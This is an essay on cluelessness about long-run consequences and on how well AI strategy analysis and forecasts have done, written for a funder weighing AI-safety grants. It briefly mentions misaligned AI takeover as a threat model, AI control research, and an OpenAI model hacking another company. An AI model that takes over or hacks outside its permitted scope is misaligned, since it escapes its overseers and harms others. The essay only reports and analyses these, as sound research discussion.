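People have good reason to help someone even though nobody can know whether helping will turn out better. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. In such cases, which Greaves calls simple, the two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out in expected value and leave only the foreseeable benefit of helping.

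Greaves's solution relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favors any of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Someone guessing the color of an unseen book could divide the possibilities into red and not red, which makes red 50% likely, or into ten colors, which makes it 10% likely. Greaves replies that people need some restricted version of the principle, for instance to interpret medical trials, and that the old woman's case clearly falls within it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

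In complex cases, people have some reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, other reasons to think the alternative's will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving a child's life also changes the size of the population for decades, and that effect may be larger than the benefit to the child. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because the arguments on one side don't have equally plausible counterparts on the other. Early warnings about AI are also a complex case. They may recruit safety researchers and also encourage people to found AI companies, and there is no equally plausible story in which silence recruits the researchers and warnings put off the founders.

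Greaves tentatively suggests that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose a warning is worth +10 if it does good and −10 if it does harm, silence is worth 0, and the evidence supports any probability of good between 30% and 70%. The warning's expected value is then anything from −4 to +4, which makes the warning and silence incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, adding a benefit of 1 to the warning would make it the better choice. Here, the range would become −3 to +5, and the two would still be incomparable.

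Greaves's liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every probability function in the set, so in such cases it permits both warning and silence. Her restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any of those functions, so it forbids both, even though everyone has to do one or the other.

### The argument from unawareness

Greaves's donor knows the main arguments on both sides. By contrast, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers people who have not thought of some of the possibilities that matter and can picture others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both a future in which AI systems turn everything within reach into paperclips and one in which they leave 1% of it to humans.

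Impartial altruism means caring equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live. In *Cluelessness* (2026), a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper, DiGiovanni argues from three premises that impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any strategy over any other.

The normative premise is that people are justified in preferring one action for its total consequences only if they have reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give that action the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that has worked before is not enough by itself, because it may have worked for reasons unrelated to total consequences.

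The conceptual premise is that if people understand the consequences only coarsely, they should not assign each action a precise expected value, because they would have no reason to pick one number over many others. They also shouldn't force themselves to say which action is better. Critics reply that a best guess is worth following if it is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about total consequences are better than chance, and that such guesses may follow something other than the truth.

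The empirical premise is that people's understanding really is that coarse for every pair of actions. One reason is that strategists know only a biased sample of the considerations, those they found interesting or their friends discussed, so the unknown ones may point in a different direction. Critics suggest treating the unknown good and bad effects as canceling out. But when people discover a new way for a project to backfire, they learn something about what else they may have missed, so they can no longer assume that the unknown effects cancel.

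DiGiovanni also works through the example of research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe even if they are misaligned. He divides the possible futures into control by misaligned AI, control by fairly benevolent humans, control by malevolent humans, and everything else. He then estimates how good each would be and how much the research changes its probability. He made up the numbers, because his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges. In each row below, changing one assumption reverses the sign of the total effect.

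| What changes | Assumption that makes the research good | Assumption that makes it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future under benevolent humans | 2.0 (total effect +0.0058) | 0.2 (total effect −0.0122) |
| Effect on the chance of AI takeover | Falls by 0.5 points (+0.0005) | Rises by 0.5 points, at the expense of other futures (−0.0045) |
| Which futures replace AI takeover | Benevolent humans only (+0.0010) | Benevolent humans in one case out of five, other futures in the rest (−0.0003) |

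In the first row, the research breaks even when a future under benevolent humans is worth 1.42, well inside his range of 0.2 to 2. The foundation's choice between poultry welfare and safety testing also depended on a break-even value, but in that case researchers could at least study chickens.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from such examples to every pair of actions. People make everyday decisions with incomplete models too, and DiGiovanni accepts that they can compare those actions well enough for ordinary purposes. He separates the two kinds of case by whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That test is reasonable, but someone has to apply it to each pair, and a single pair whose comparison didn't depend on such choices would refute the premise as stated. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a difficult question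 is different from one that nobody could answer however carefully they investigated. But in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from July 2026, DiGiovanni accepted that enough information and modelling could in principle end cluelessness, though he thought the bar was very high.

DiGiovanni also thinks people have a poor record of noticing what matters, and cites early warnings about AI as an example. A commenter in the session disagreed, arguing that people knew the warnings could do harm but misjudged how much. By 2011, Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. In 2015, someone told the commenter that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for such warnings, was doing net harm for this reason. DiGiovanni replied that people knew about the risk only vaguely, and gave it too little weight because they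 had not pictured how it would come about. If the commenter is right, more careful estimates could have prevented the mistake, but if DiGiovanni is right, people making estimates today probably have similar gaps in their understanding.

Even if all three premises hold, people can have reasons to act that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion. A foundation could support SB 53's whistleblower protections because it is wrong to punish people for reporting danger, whatever the law's effects in a thousand years.

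### The reply that acting increases awareness

A natural reply is that people discover new considerations by acting. *The Learning Trap*, an essay from July 2026, tested this reply with simulations. The software engineer who posted it disclosed that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote all of the text and code. The engineer chose the line of argument from several that the model proposed, and reproduced the results.

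In the first simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses either a safe option worth 0 or one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of which are harmful. Whenever it tries a project, it gets a noisy signal of that project's value. There were 300 runs of 500 steps each.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Holds one set of probabilities and favors projects that look good on them | About 661 |
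| Free picker | Holds a range of probabilities and picks at random among options that nothing clearly beats | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Holds the same range, but acts only if a project looks good on every probability in it | 0 |

The gap between 661 and 670 is noise. An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770, so both did well. The free picker follows Greaves's liberal rule. It began with eleven options it couldn't rank, was down to fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one. The defaulter didn't act in any run, so its range of estimates never narrowed. The same happened when most projects were harmful and the signals were noisier.

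This result depends on feedback about the outcome that matters, which the second simulation removes. An agent chooses once between two actions, one as good as the other is bad, and never sees the outcome. Over 200,000 trials, agents that acted on a best guess averaged +0.001, the same as agents that flipped a coin, and neither average differed meaningfully from zero. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such choices.

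A third model is about the growth of awareness itself. Staying in a familiar field earns 1 per step for $T$ steps. Entering an unfamiliar one reveals at once whether it is favorable, in which case it earns 2 per step, or harmful, in which case the agent suffers a single loss of $c$, wastes a step and goes back. Exploring therefore gains $T$ with probability $p$ and loses $c+1$ otherwise, so it is better on average if

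$$p > \frac{c+1}{T+c+1}$$

If the loss is 50, exploring is better when $p$ is above 34% with 100 steps, or above 9% with 500. An agent with 500 steps that knows only that $p$ is between 15% and 90% should explore, because exploring is better at every probability in that range. The agent can compare the two policies even though it doesn't know whether the unfamiliar field is good or bad.

#### DiGiovanni's answers

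DiGiovanni replied in the comments that he had never recommended inaction. He claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favor any option, including doing nothing, and that people can then choose for other reasons. The engineer accepted this. The defaulter's score of 0 is therefore a warning to funders who treat doubt as a reason to do nothing, but it isn't evidence against DiGiovanni's argument.

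His second answer is that it is much easier to become aware of new considerations than of all those that could reverse the verdict. In the third model, a single visit reveals everything. Bostrom's example of nanotechnology funding is closer to real strategy, because someone who stopped after any of its six reversals would have learned a lot but might still have been wrong.

DiGiovanni's third answer is that nobody knows $T$. With a loss of 50 and a 15% chance that the field is favorable, exploring is better on average only if the agent has at least 290 steps. If $T$ could be anywhere from 100 to 500, the two policies are incomparable again, because exploring loses 28 on average at $T = 100$ and gains 32 at $T = 500$. In AI strategy, $T$ might also depend on the choice, because a project that speeds up a dangerous takeoff could shorten the time people have to use what they learned from it.

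The second and third answers together refute the general claim that acting resolves cluelessness. People who keep trying things do still learn whatever the feedback measures. For the foundation, that includes how receptive lawmakers are and how companies respond. The engineer ended by asking what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of their actions.

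### What evidence could reveal the sign

As with the pilot bill, an observation is evidence of a good long-run effect only if it is more likely when the effect is good than when it is bad. People have proposed several ways to overcome cluelessness about long-run effects, and each depends on different observations.

#### Near-term proxies

Strategists could judge early warnings by effects that appear within a few years. The number of safety researchers is a poor measure, because warnings would have increased it even if they did more harm than good by prompting new AI companies. Two better questions are whether the founders who took the warnings seriously now run safer companies than their rivals, and whether those companies attracted money and staff that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. The answers would differ depending on whether the warnings lowered or raised the risk of catastrophe.

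Even a good proxy covers only part of the path from an intervention to its long-run effects. Suppose evidence makes the foundation 90% sure that the warnings reduced the risk of AI takeover, and it is between 40% and 90% sure that preventing a takeover makes the distant future better. If the two are independent, the chance that the warnings had a good effect on the distant future is between 42% and 82%. Even if the foundation were certain that the warnings reduced the risk, the range would only change to between 40% and 90%. A record of accurate forecasts over several years may not help it judge whether preventing a takeover makes the distant future better. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni said he saw no reason to expect such accuracy to carry over to total consequences with enough precision, even if AI made the forecasts much better.

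Most people are far more than 40% sure that preventing an AI takeover is good. For them, the second link is not the problem, so near-term proxies are very useful.

#### Effects that fade

If an action's effects shrink quickly, its distant consequences hardly matter. Greaves's argument about children doesn't rule this out, because the effects it describes are unpredictable and cancel out in expected value. The distant consequences matter only if the action's systematic effects last. Historians and economists can study this by tracing how much difference old laws and institutions still make. The commenter who disputed the early-warnings example noted that this research generally finds weaker effects than people might imagine.

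Evidence that effects fade wouldn't show whether the distant effects are good or bad, but it would make the answer matter less. If an effect halves every 30 years, 90% of its total comes in the first century. AI may be an exception, because a takeover, or a government that used AI to make its rule permanent, might last indefinitely. Suppose a project's ordinary effect starts at 1 unit a year and halves every 30 years, for a total of about 43 units. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the project also causes a change of 1 unit a year for 100,000 years adds 50 units in expectation. Nobody can look up how long such changes have lasted in the past.

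#### Keeping options open

The foundation could save its money, or favor reversible actions, until people understand more. DiGiovanni thinks people should do this if they accept his other premises but believe that the empirical one does not apply to cautious choices.

He doubts that they do. Suppose a foundation that spends years studying will find a project worth between +1 and +2, while one that doesn't will back a project worth anything from −100 to +100. Neither choice is better on every assumption, so his rule gives no reason to study. Many funders would reject the rule because it gives them no reason to avoid a possible loss of 100. But a foundation that waits may also miss a grant it could make only this year, and savings are of little use to a foundation that expects a takeoff before it will be ready to spend them.

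Waiting makes more sense if later decision-makers will know better, and there is some evidence on whether they will. The commenter thought that discoveries of new crucial considerations had slowed, and that strategists now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016. The slowdown would be a good sign, unless it happened because people stopped looking. DiGiovanni guessed that cluelessness is decreasing slightly, mainly because people living through rapid AI progress are better placed to reason about the far future than earlier generations were. He has also suggested testing forecasting methods in fields where new crucial considerations have been found often and in fields where they have been found rarely, to see which methods still work when such discoveries are common.

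#### Bracketing

Bracketing means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and choosing based on the rest. A donor who can't tell whether a larger population is good would give bednets because they save children. No observation could show that the effects set aside are good, but bracketing doesn't need one because it replaces the long-run question with one that people can investigate.

The verdict can depend on which effects are bracketed. One person might bracket everything except the safety researchers whom early warnings clearly recruited, and conclude that the warnings helped, while another might count only the new competitors they clearly encouraged, and conclude that they did harm. A defender of bracketing therefore needs a principled way to divide up the effects, such as a cutoff in time, and a reason to prefer that division to others.

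DiGiovanni thinks people who accept bracketing should arguably put near-term causes first. That wouldn't necessarily exclude work on AI, because a catastrophe would kill people alive today. A project that cut the chance of human extinction in the next 20 years by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, without counting future generations. But the foundation would still need to know whether its project lowers that chance or raises it, as it would have with early warnings. To find out, it could study how lawmakers and companies respond to the project, and how much time there is before a takeoff.

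## How well strategic analysis has done

The foundation can learn little from pilots about takeoff speed, moral weight or effects over centuries. Before it pays people to analyze those questions, it should check how well such analysis has worked. Strategists have done this work for more than a decade, and some wrote down predictions that anyone can now compare with events.

### The case for strategy research

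Rozendal and colleagues divide research into a sequence of values, strategy and tactics. Values research is about what to aim for, such as the lowest possible existential risk. Strategy research is about how to pursue that aim, for instance how to divide money among the different risks. Tactics research concerns narrower questions within one part of the plan. If that part is easing competition between AI developers, one question might be how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other. People who skip strategy research still act on a strategy they have never examined, such as trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important.

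They expected each kind of research to start slowly, while its problems are still poorly understood, and then to speed up as each answer suggests several new questions. Progress slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and extra money should then go to the next kind of research down the spine. They thought that work on existential risk was still at the strategy stage. They accepted that the sooner someone expects a dangerous event such as human-level AI, the stronger the case for acting on a best guess. That exception applies to more people now than when they wrote.

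Their main evidence of past success is that strategic thinking led people to see AI and synthetic biology as possible existential risks. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, which covers much the same work under another name, gives more examples. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom were among the first to ask whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, and Anthropic now works on the question. Work by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng helped start the study of wild animal welfare.

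These examples show that strategic analysis has been influential, but not that it was right. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario discussed below, but that is not evidence that its forecast is accurate. The examples also include only ideas that caught on. Nobody seems to have counted the ones that didn't, so the success rate is unknown.

### Reasons to expect less from now on

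A commenter on the post by Rozendal and colleagues thought this kind of research had found almost all the crucial considerations it reliably could. The commenter thought many more probably existed but that people would not find them this way. Rozendal and colleagues could refute this, the commenter said, by producing valuable strategy research within a few years.

Those years have passed, and the commenter looks mostly right about considerations that reverse a strategy. The idea that AI might end humanity moved people into a new field. Later work, such as Forethought's models of an intelligence explosion, has mostly helped people already in that field decide what to measure. 80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy with helping to widen the range of AI risks that people work on to include AI-engineered pandemics and people's gradual loss of power to AI. That is useful, but it added to existing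 priorities without overturning them.

The same commenter objected that insight should run up the spine as well as down, and the authors agreed that their picture glossed over this. For example, measurements from METR's visit to Anthropic led Davidson to revise his view of one step in his model of takeoff, which more theory would probably not have done. Rozendal also conceded that the post should have warned against trying to change what policymakers do before having a strategy, rather than against "interacting" with them. Watching a government from the inside, or interviewing its staff, teaches a lot and risks much less.

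Good strategic judgement may also be rarer than good research, because people get so little feedback on it. Someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks often learns quickly that an idea has failed, while someone with a theory about how governments will react to superintelligence can be wrong for twenty years and never find out. A strong research record is therefore only moderate evidence of good strategic judgement, though audiences often treat it as much stronger evidence. 80,000 Hours warns prospective strategists that the AI systems and political conditions they study often don't exist yet, so they can't check their conclusions against reality.

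### What seemed clear in early 2023

Some conclusions can be checked. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum post, argued that the strategic picture had recently become much clearer. It was written between August 2022, when the CHIPS Act it mentions became US law, and 3 February 2023, when a newsletter linked to it. Its main claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

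| Claim in the post | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is plausibly 5 to 10 years away | AI does a growing share of AI research, but people still lead most of it | Looks good, not settled |
| Large language models, or something like them, may lead to AGI | The leading developers still build on them | Looks good |
| Language models are better understood as simulators than as agents | Companies deploy them as agents, and an OpenAI model hacked another company | Wrong |
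| DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Brain or Meta's FAIR will build AGI, because few others can afford the computing power | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which merged its two laboratories, have the strongest public models | Right so far |
| China is increasingly unlikely to beat the United States to AGI | China's best models trail by some months | Right so far, narrowly |
| Research agendas such as ELK, which tries to make models reveal what they know, are promising | Nobody has a reliable method | No result yet |

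This is a decent record, though several claims were safe to make soon after ChatGPT's release, and none came with a probability. The post predicted the leading companies well, but its reasoning has held up less well. The author thought computing power would decide the race, but according to Kaplan, better algorithms have mattered more in recent years.

The mistake about simulators led the author to infer that developers might use language models for safety research without fully aligning them first, since a simulator would be less dangerous than an agent. A funder who accepted this would have underestimated the risk of handing safety research to AI.

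The author's view of takeoff speed changed most. In the comments, the author first guessed that it would take a year or two to get from unremarkable AI systems to AI, or whoever controls it, running the world. In a later edit, the author withdrew this "after further reflection" and gave a median of 3.5 years, with a 90% range from 6 months to 15 years. The post's main argument was that strategists should combine such estimates into one model that guides action, but with a range that wide, the foundation could not have used the model to decide whether to back a state bill.

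### Scoring *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote a scenario of the next few years detailed enough for people to grade. In one of its two endings, AI companies race ahead and have superintelligence by December 2027. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later.

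*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years away would take 27 to 34 months.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Models score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
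| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's did by October 2025 |
| It is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| China's best models are about 6 months behind | About 4 months on one index, which may understate the gap |
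| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could by August |

The overall percentage depends on how the graders count. In February, averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August the graders dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, which may partly explain the rise since February. They also graded their own work, though they were open about their methods.

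Other assessments have reached broadly similar conclusions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has no connection with the scenario's team, followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for a year. By then, 14 had come true, 13 were ahead or on track, 4 were behind, and 22 were too early or too unclear to call. Predictions about danger tended to come true sooner than predictions about ability. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before the scenario had a model doing so. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the team's models in 2025 and concluded that progress would be slower. A year later, one of them wrote that many specific predictions looked "scarily close" to what had happened.

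These results compare reasonably well with other published forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The comparison is rough, because forecasters can be right more often by making safer predictions.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the scenario's biggest error was predicting that people would care about AI much more than surveys now show, though the survey chosen to measure this may not have been a good one. A foundation that had planned a public campaign around that prediction would have wasted money, which a cheap poll could have prevented. The scenario was also wrong about how the Chinese government would act. Its better predictions were mostly about revenue, computing power and software, which could be forecast by extending existing trends.

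The part of the scenario that matters most to the foundation, the takeoff, remains untested. In the scenario, AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, gave a median of about a year from there to superintelligence, but their 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. One input was how long people would need to complete the last step without AI, for which their median was 95 years and their range was 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They saw no alternative, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. Good predictions of 2025 revenue do little to support the judgements in the takeoff forecast.

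Kokotajlo's own dates have moved both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he was struck that three methods of estimating the date gave nearly the same answer, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent estimates.

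### What the experts expected

Surveys of experts avoid depending on one person's guesses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, of experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

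The panel also predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began and while it was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months had already happened.

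An earlier survey by the same institute did worse. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, ten months after the survey came out, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year. One surprise of that size could be bad luck, but there have been several, mostly in the same direction.

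Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and Todd underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Their good score is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because they have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress and would have looked good in any fast period. All these forecasts were also scored on the same period of unexpectedly fast progress, so they amount to far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

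Accuracy on short-term questions may not show whom to trust on long-term ones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the answers that superforecasters and subject experts gave in 2022 to 38 short-term questions, and found the two groups equally accurate overall. The groups had disagreed sharply about the danger from AI, even after months of organized argument, and their equal accuracy doesn't help decide which to trust about AI.

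#### Evidence that would settle the disputes

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, points out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so they can't be used to check a forecasting method. It also found that much of the apparent disagreement is about definitions. In one large survey, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

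The review identifies evidence that could settle some of the remaining disputes. One is whether developers can reach AGI by giving today's kind of model more computing power and data. The review recommends watching whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike anything in their training. This test has become less conclusive because so much recent progress came from better algorithms in smaller runs, which both sides can claim as support. The dispute over how quickly AGI would change the economy looks harder to settle. According to the review, people may have to wait until much more capable systems run into real obstacles.

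### Three uses of analysis

Analysis has done best at finding questions. Strategists asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether AI systems could matter morally, years before companies or governments did. Later modelling identified quantities that METR and others could measure. New questions of that importance may now be rarer. People usually learn whether a question is worth asking only after someone has spent money on it.

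Analysis is also good at ruling out answers that don't fit together, and this takes little new data. The AGI question in the 2026 survey asked panelists when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Critics commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, found that its first report had mishandled a question of this kind, and the institute revised the report. *AI 2027* benefited from a similar correction after an error was found in a published graph. AI's progress on longer coding tasks was running at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the underlying model. The foundation can check its own plans for the same kind of inconsistency, such as expecting a very fast takeoff while relying on a new state law.

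Strategic analysis is weakest at estimating quantities. Careful forecasters looking a year or two ahead were often within a factor of two on quantities with a clear trend. But estimates of takeoff speed and the date of AGI differ by decades, and forecasters have revised their own by years. Funding a better estimate is therefore usually a poor use of the foundation's money, unless the work includes measuring something.

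A foundation can still use the ranges. RAND's review advises decision-makers to prepare for several plausible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them change course. One of its examples is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research by August 2026, up from almost none six months earlier. The two measures are not identical, but a foundation that adopted this trigger would need to decide soon what to do when the figure passes 50%.

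## When acting on a question changes its answer

Reflexivity occurs when studying, forecasting or acting on a question changes its answer. A foundation that plans to change course when Claude leads half of Anthropic's research is assuming that its own plans won't affect that share. Astronomers can safely make this kind of assumption because, as Merton (1948) points out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. The foundation can't be as sure, because people hear forecasts about themselves and react to them.

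The American sociologist Robert Merton described a bank that is sound in 1932 but fails when a rumor that it is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. The opposite, which he called a suicidal prophecy, is now usually called self-defeating. For example, a prediction that a bill will pass easily may rouse opponents who then defeat it.

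Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to recognize afterwards. When a rumor causes a bank to fail, the failure looks like proof that the rumor was right. Merton's main example was white union members who kept Black workers out because they considered them strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could find few jobs except those of strikers. Merton concluded that exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun admitting Black workers. Evidence that an effect goes away once people remove the suspected cause is much stronger than evidence that one thing happened after another.

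### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Social scientists used to argue about whether anyone could publish a correct forecast of human affairs, given that people might react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public forecast can be right if the forecaster allows for the reaction. Suppose a respected forecaster announces a probability $p$ that a bill will pass, and a higher number brings out more opponents, so that the true chance becomes

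$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

If the forecaster announces 80%, the true chance falls to 32%. If the forecaster announces 32%, it rises to 61%. The only accurate announcement is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

An accurate number exists for many other reactions too. The true chance $f(p)$ can't be below 0 when the forecaster announces 0, or above 1 when the forecaster announces 1, so $f(p) - p$ is zero or more at $p = 0$ and zero or less at $p = 1$. If $f$ has no sudden jumps, then $f(p) = p$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call that value a fixed point.

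A forecaster who doesn't know $f$ could find the fixed point by trial and error, announcing each time the chance that the last announcement produced. If the first announcement were 80%, the next would be 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and so on towards 50%. This works because each extra point of announced probability lowers the true chance by only 0.6 points. If it lowered the chance by 1.2 points and the fixed point were still 50%, a forecaster who began at 60% would go to 38%, 64% and 33%, moving further from 50% each time.

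Accurate prediction is harder when people's response to a forecast jumps suddenly. Suppose opponents ignore the bill until a forecaster gives it at least a 50% chance, and then campaign hard, so that its true chance is 70% if the forecast is below 50% and 30% otherwise. No single announcement is accurate. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economic models, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events. One way to reconcile such results is to require accuracy only on average. A forecaster who alternated between 49% and 51% over many similar bills would see about half of them pass. The average would be right, but each forecast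 would be off by 21 points, so it would be little help to a foundation with only one bill.

### The stable forecast and the best one

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of statistical models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

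"Performative Prediction" distinguishes between stable and optimal forecasts, which can be different. A stable forecast is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so a forecaster who looks at the results has no reason to change it. An optimal forecast has the lowest error of all possible forecasts, when each is judged against the outcomes it would produce.

Suppose optimism helps a bill because legislators like to be on the winning side, so that announcing a probability $p$ of passage makes the true chance $0.4 + 0.4p$. The stable forecast, which matches the chance it produces, is 67%. If the forecaster is scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting passage as 1 and defeat as 0, announcing 67% gives an average error of 0.22. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and gives an average error of 0.20, even though the forecast is 20 points too high.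 A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that forecasters can improve their score by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable.

A different forecast might do more good than either of these. In the first example, the bill has its best chance, 80%, if everyone believes it will fail. Its supporters would be tempted to understate its chances, and people who noticed would stop trusting their forecasts. The foundation would do better to leave public forecasts of its own bill to someone with no stake in it.

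### A pilot that alerts opponents

In the earlier campaign example, trying a narrow bill first was worth 3.1, compared with 2 for starting the main campaign immediately. That calculation assumed that the narrow bill didn't change lawmakers' views. Suppose instead that it alerts opponents, who turn a quarter of the receptive legislatures hostile before the main campaign starts.

The chance that the pilot succeeds and lawmakers are still receptive is now 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30. The chance that it succeeds and they are hostile is 0.25. The foundation still stays out after a failure, so the plan is worth

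$$0.30 \times 10 - 0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$$

This is less than the 2 it could expect from acting at once. The pilot is still good evidence of what lawmakers thought when they voted on it, but some of them have since changed their minds. A foundation that overlooked this would expect a payoff of 5.6 from campaigning after a success, when the correct figure would be 2.7.

The pilot breaks even if opponents turn about 17% of receptive legislatures. SB 1047 is a crude check on whether that is likely. While companies campaigned against it, yes votes in the California Senate fell from 32 to 30, a loss of about 6%. But a campaign can also work through the governor, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

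Pilots can also make lawmakers more receptive. If the narrow bill reassured lawmakers and made a quarter of the hostile legislatures receptive, without alerting anyone, the plan would be worth 4. The foundation would then campaign whether the pilot succeeded or failed, so none of the gain would come from information. Such a pilot is an early part of the campaign, and the foundation should judge it by how well it persuades.

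### Whether SB 1047 brought on the industry's spending

The companies' political spending is the clearest candidate for a reaction of this kind. Rogelberg (2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections to 2024 and SB 1047 in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. He doubted that any of it would necessarily have happened without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws.

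The dates are evidence against SB 1047 as the origin of Andreessen Horowitz's political spending. On 14 December 2023, nearly eight weeks before Wiener introduced the bill, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would fund candidates who favored technology and oppose those who did not. He already objected to regulating AI by "math, FLOPs", meaning the number of arithmetic operations, which SB 1047 later used to define the models it covered. In July 2024, during the fight over the bill and half a year after the firm committed to political spending, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was the greatest threat to technology startups.

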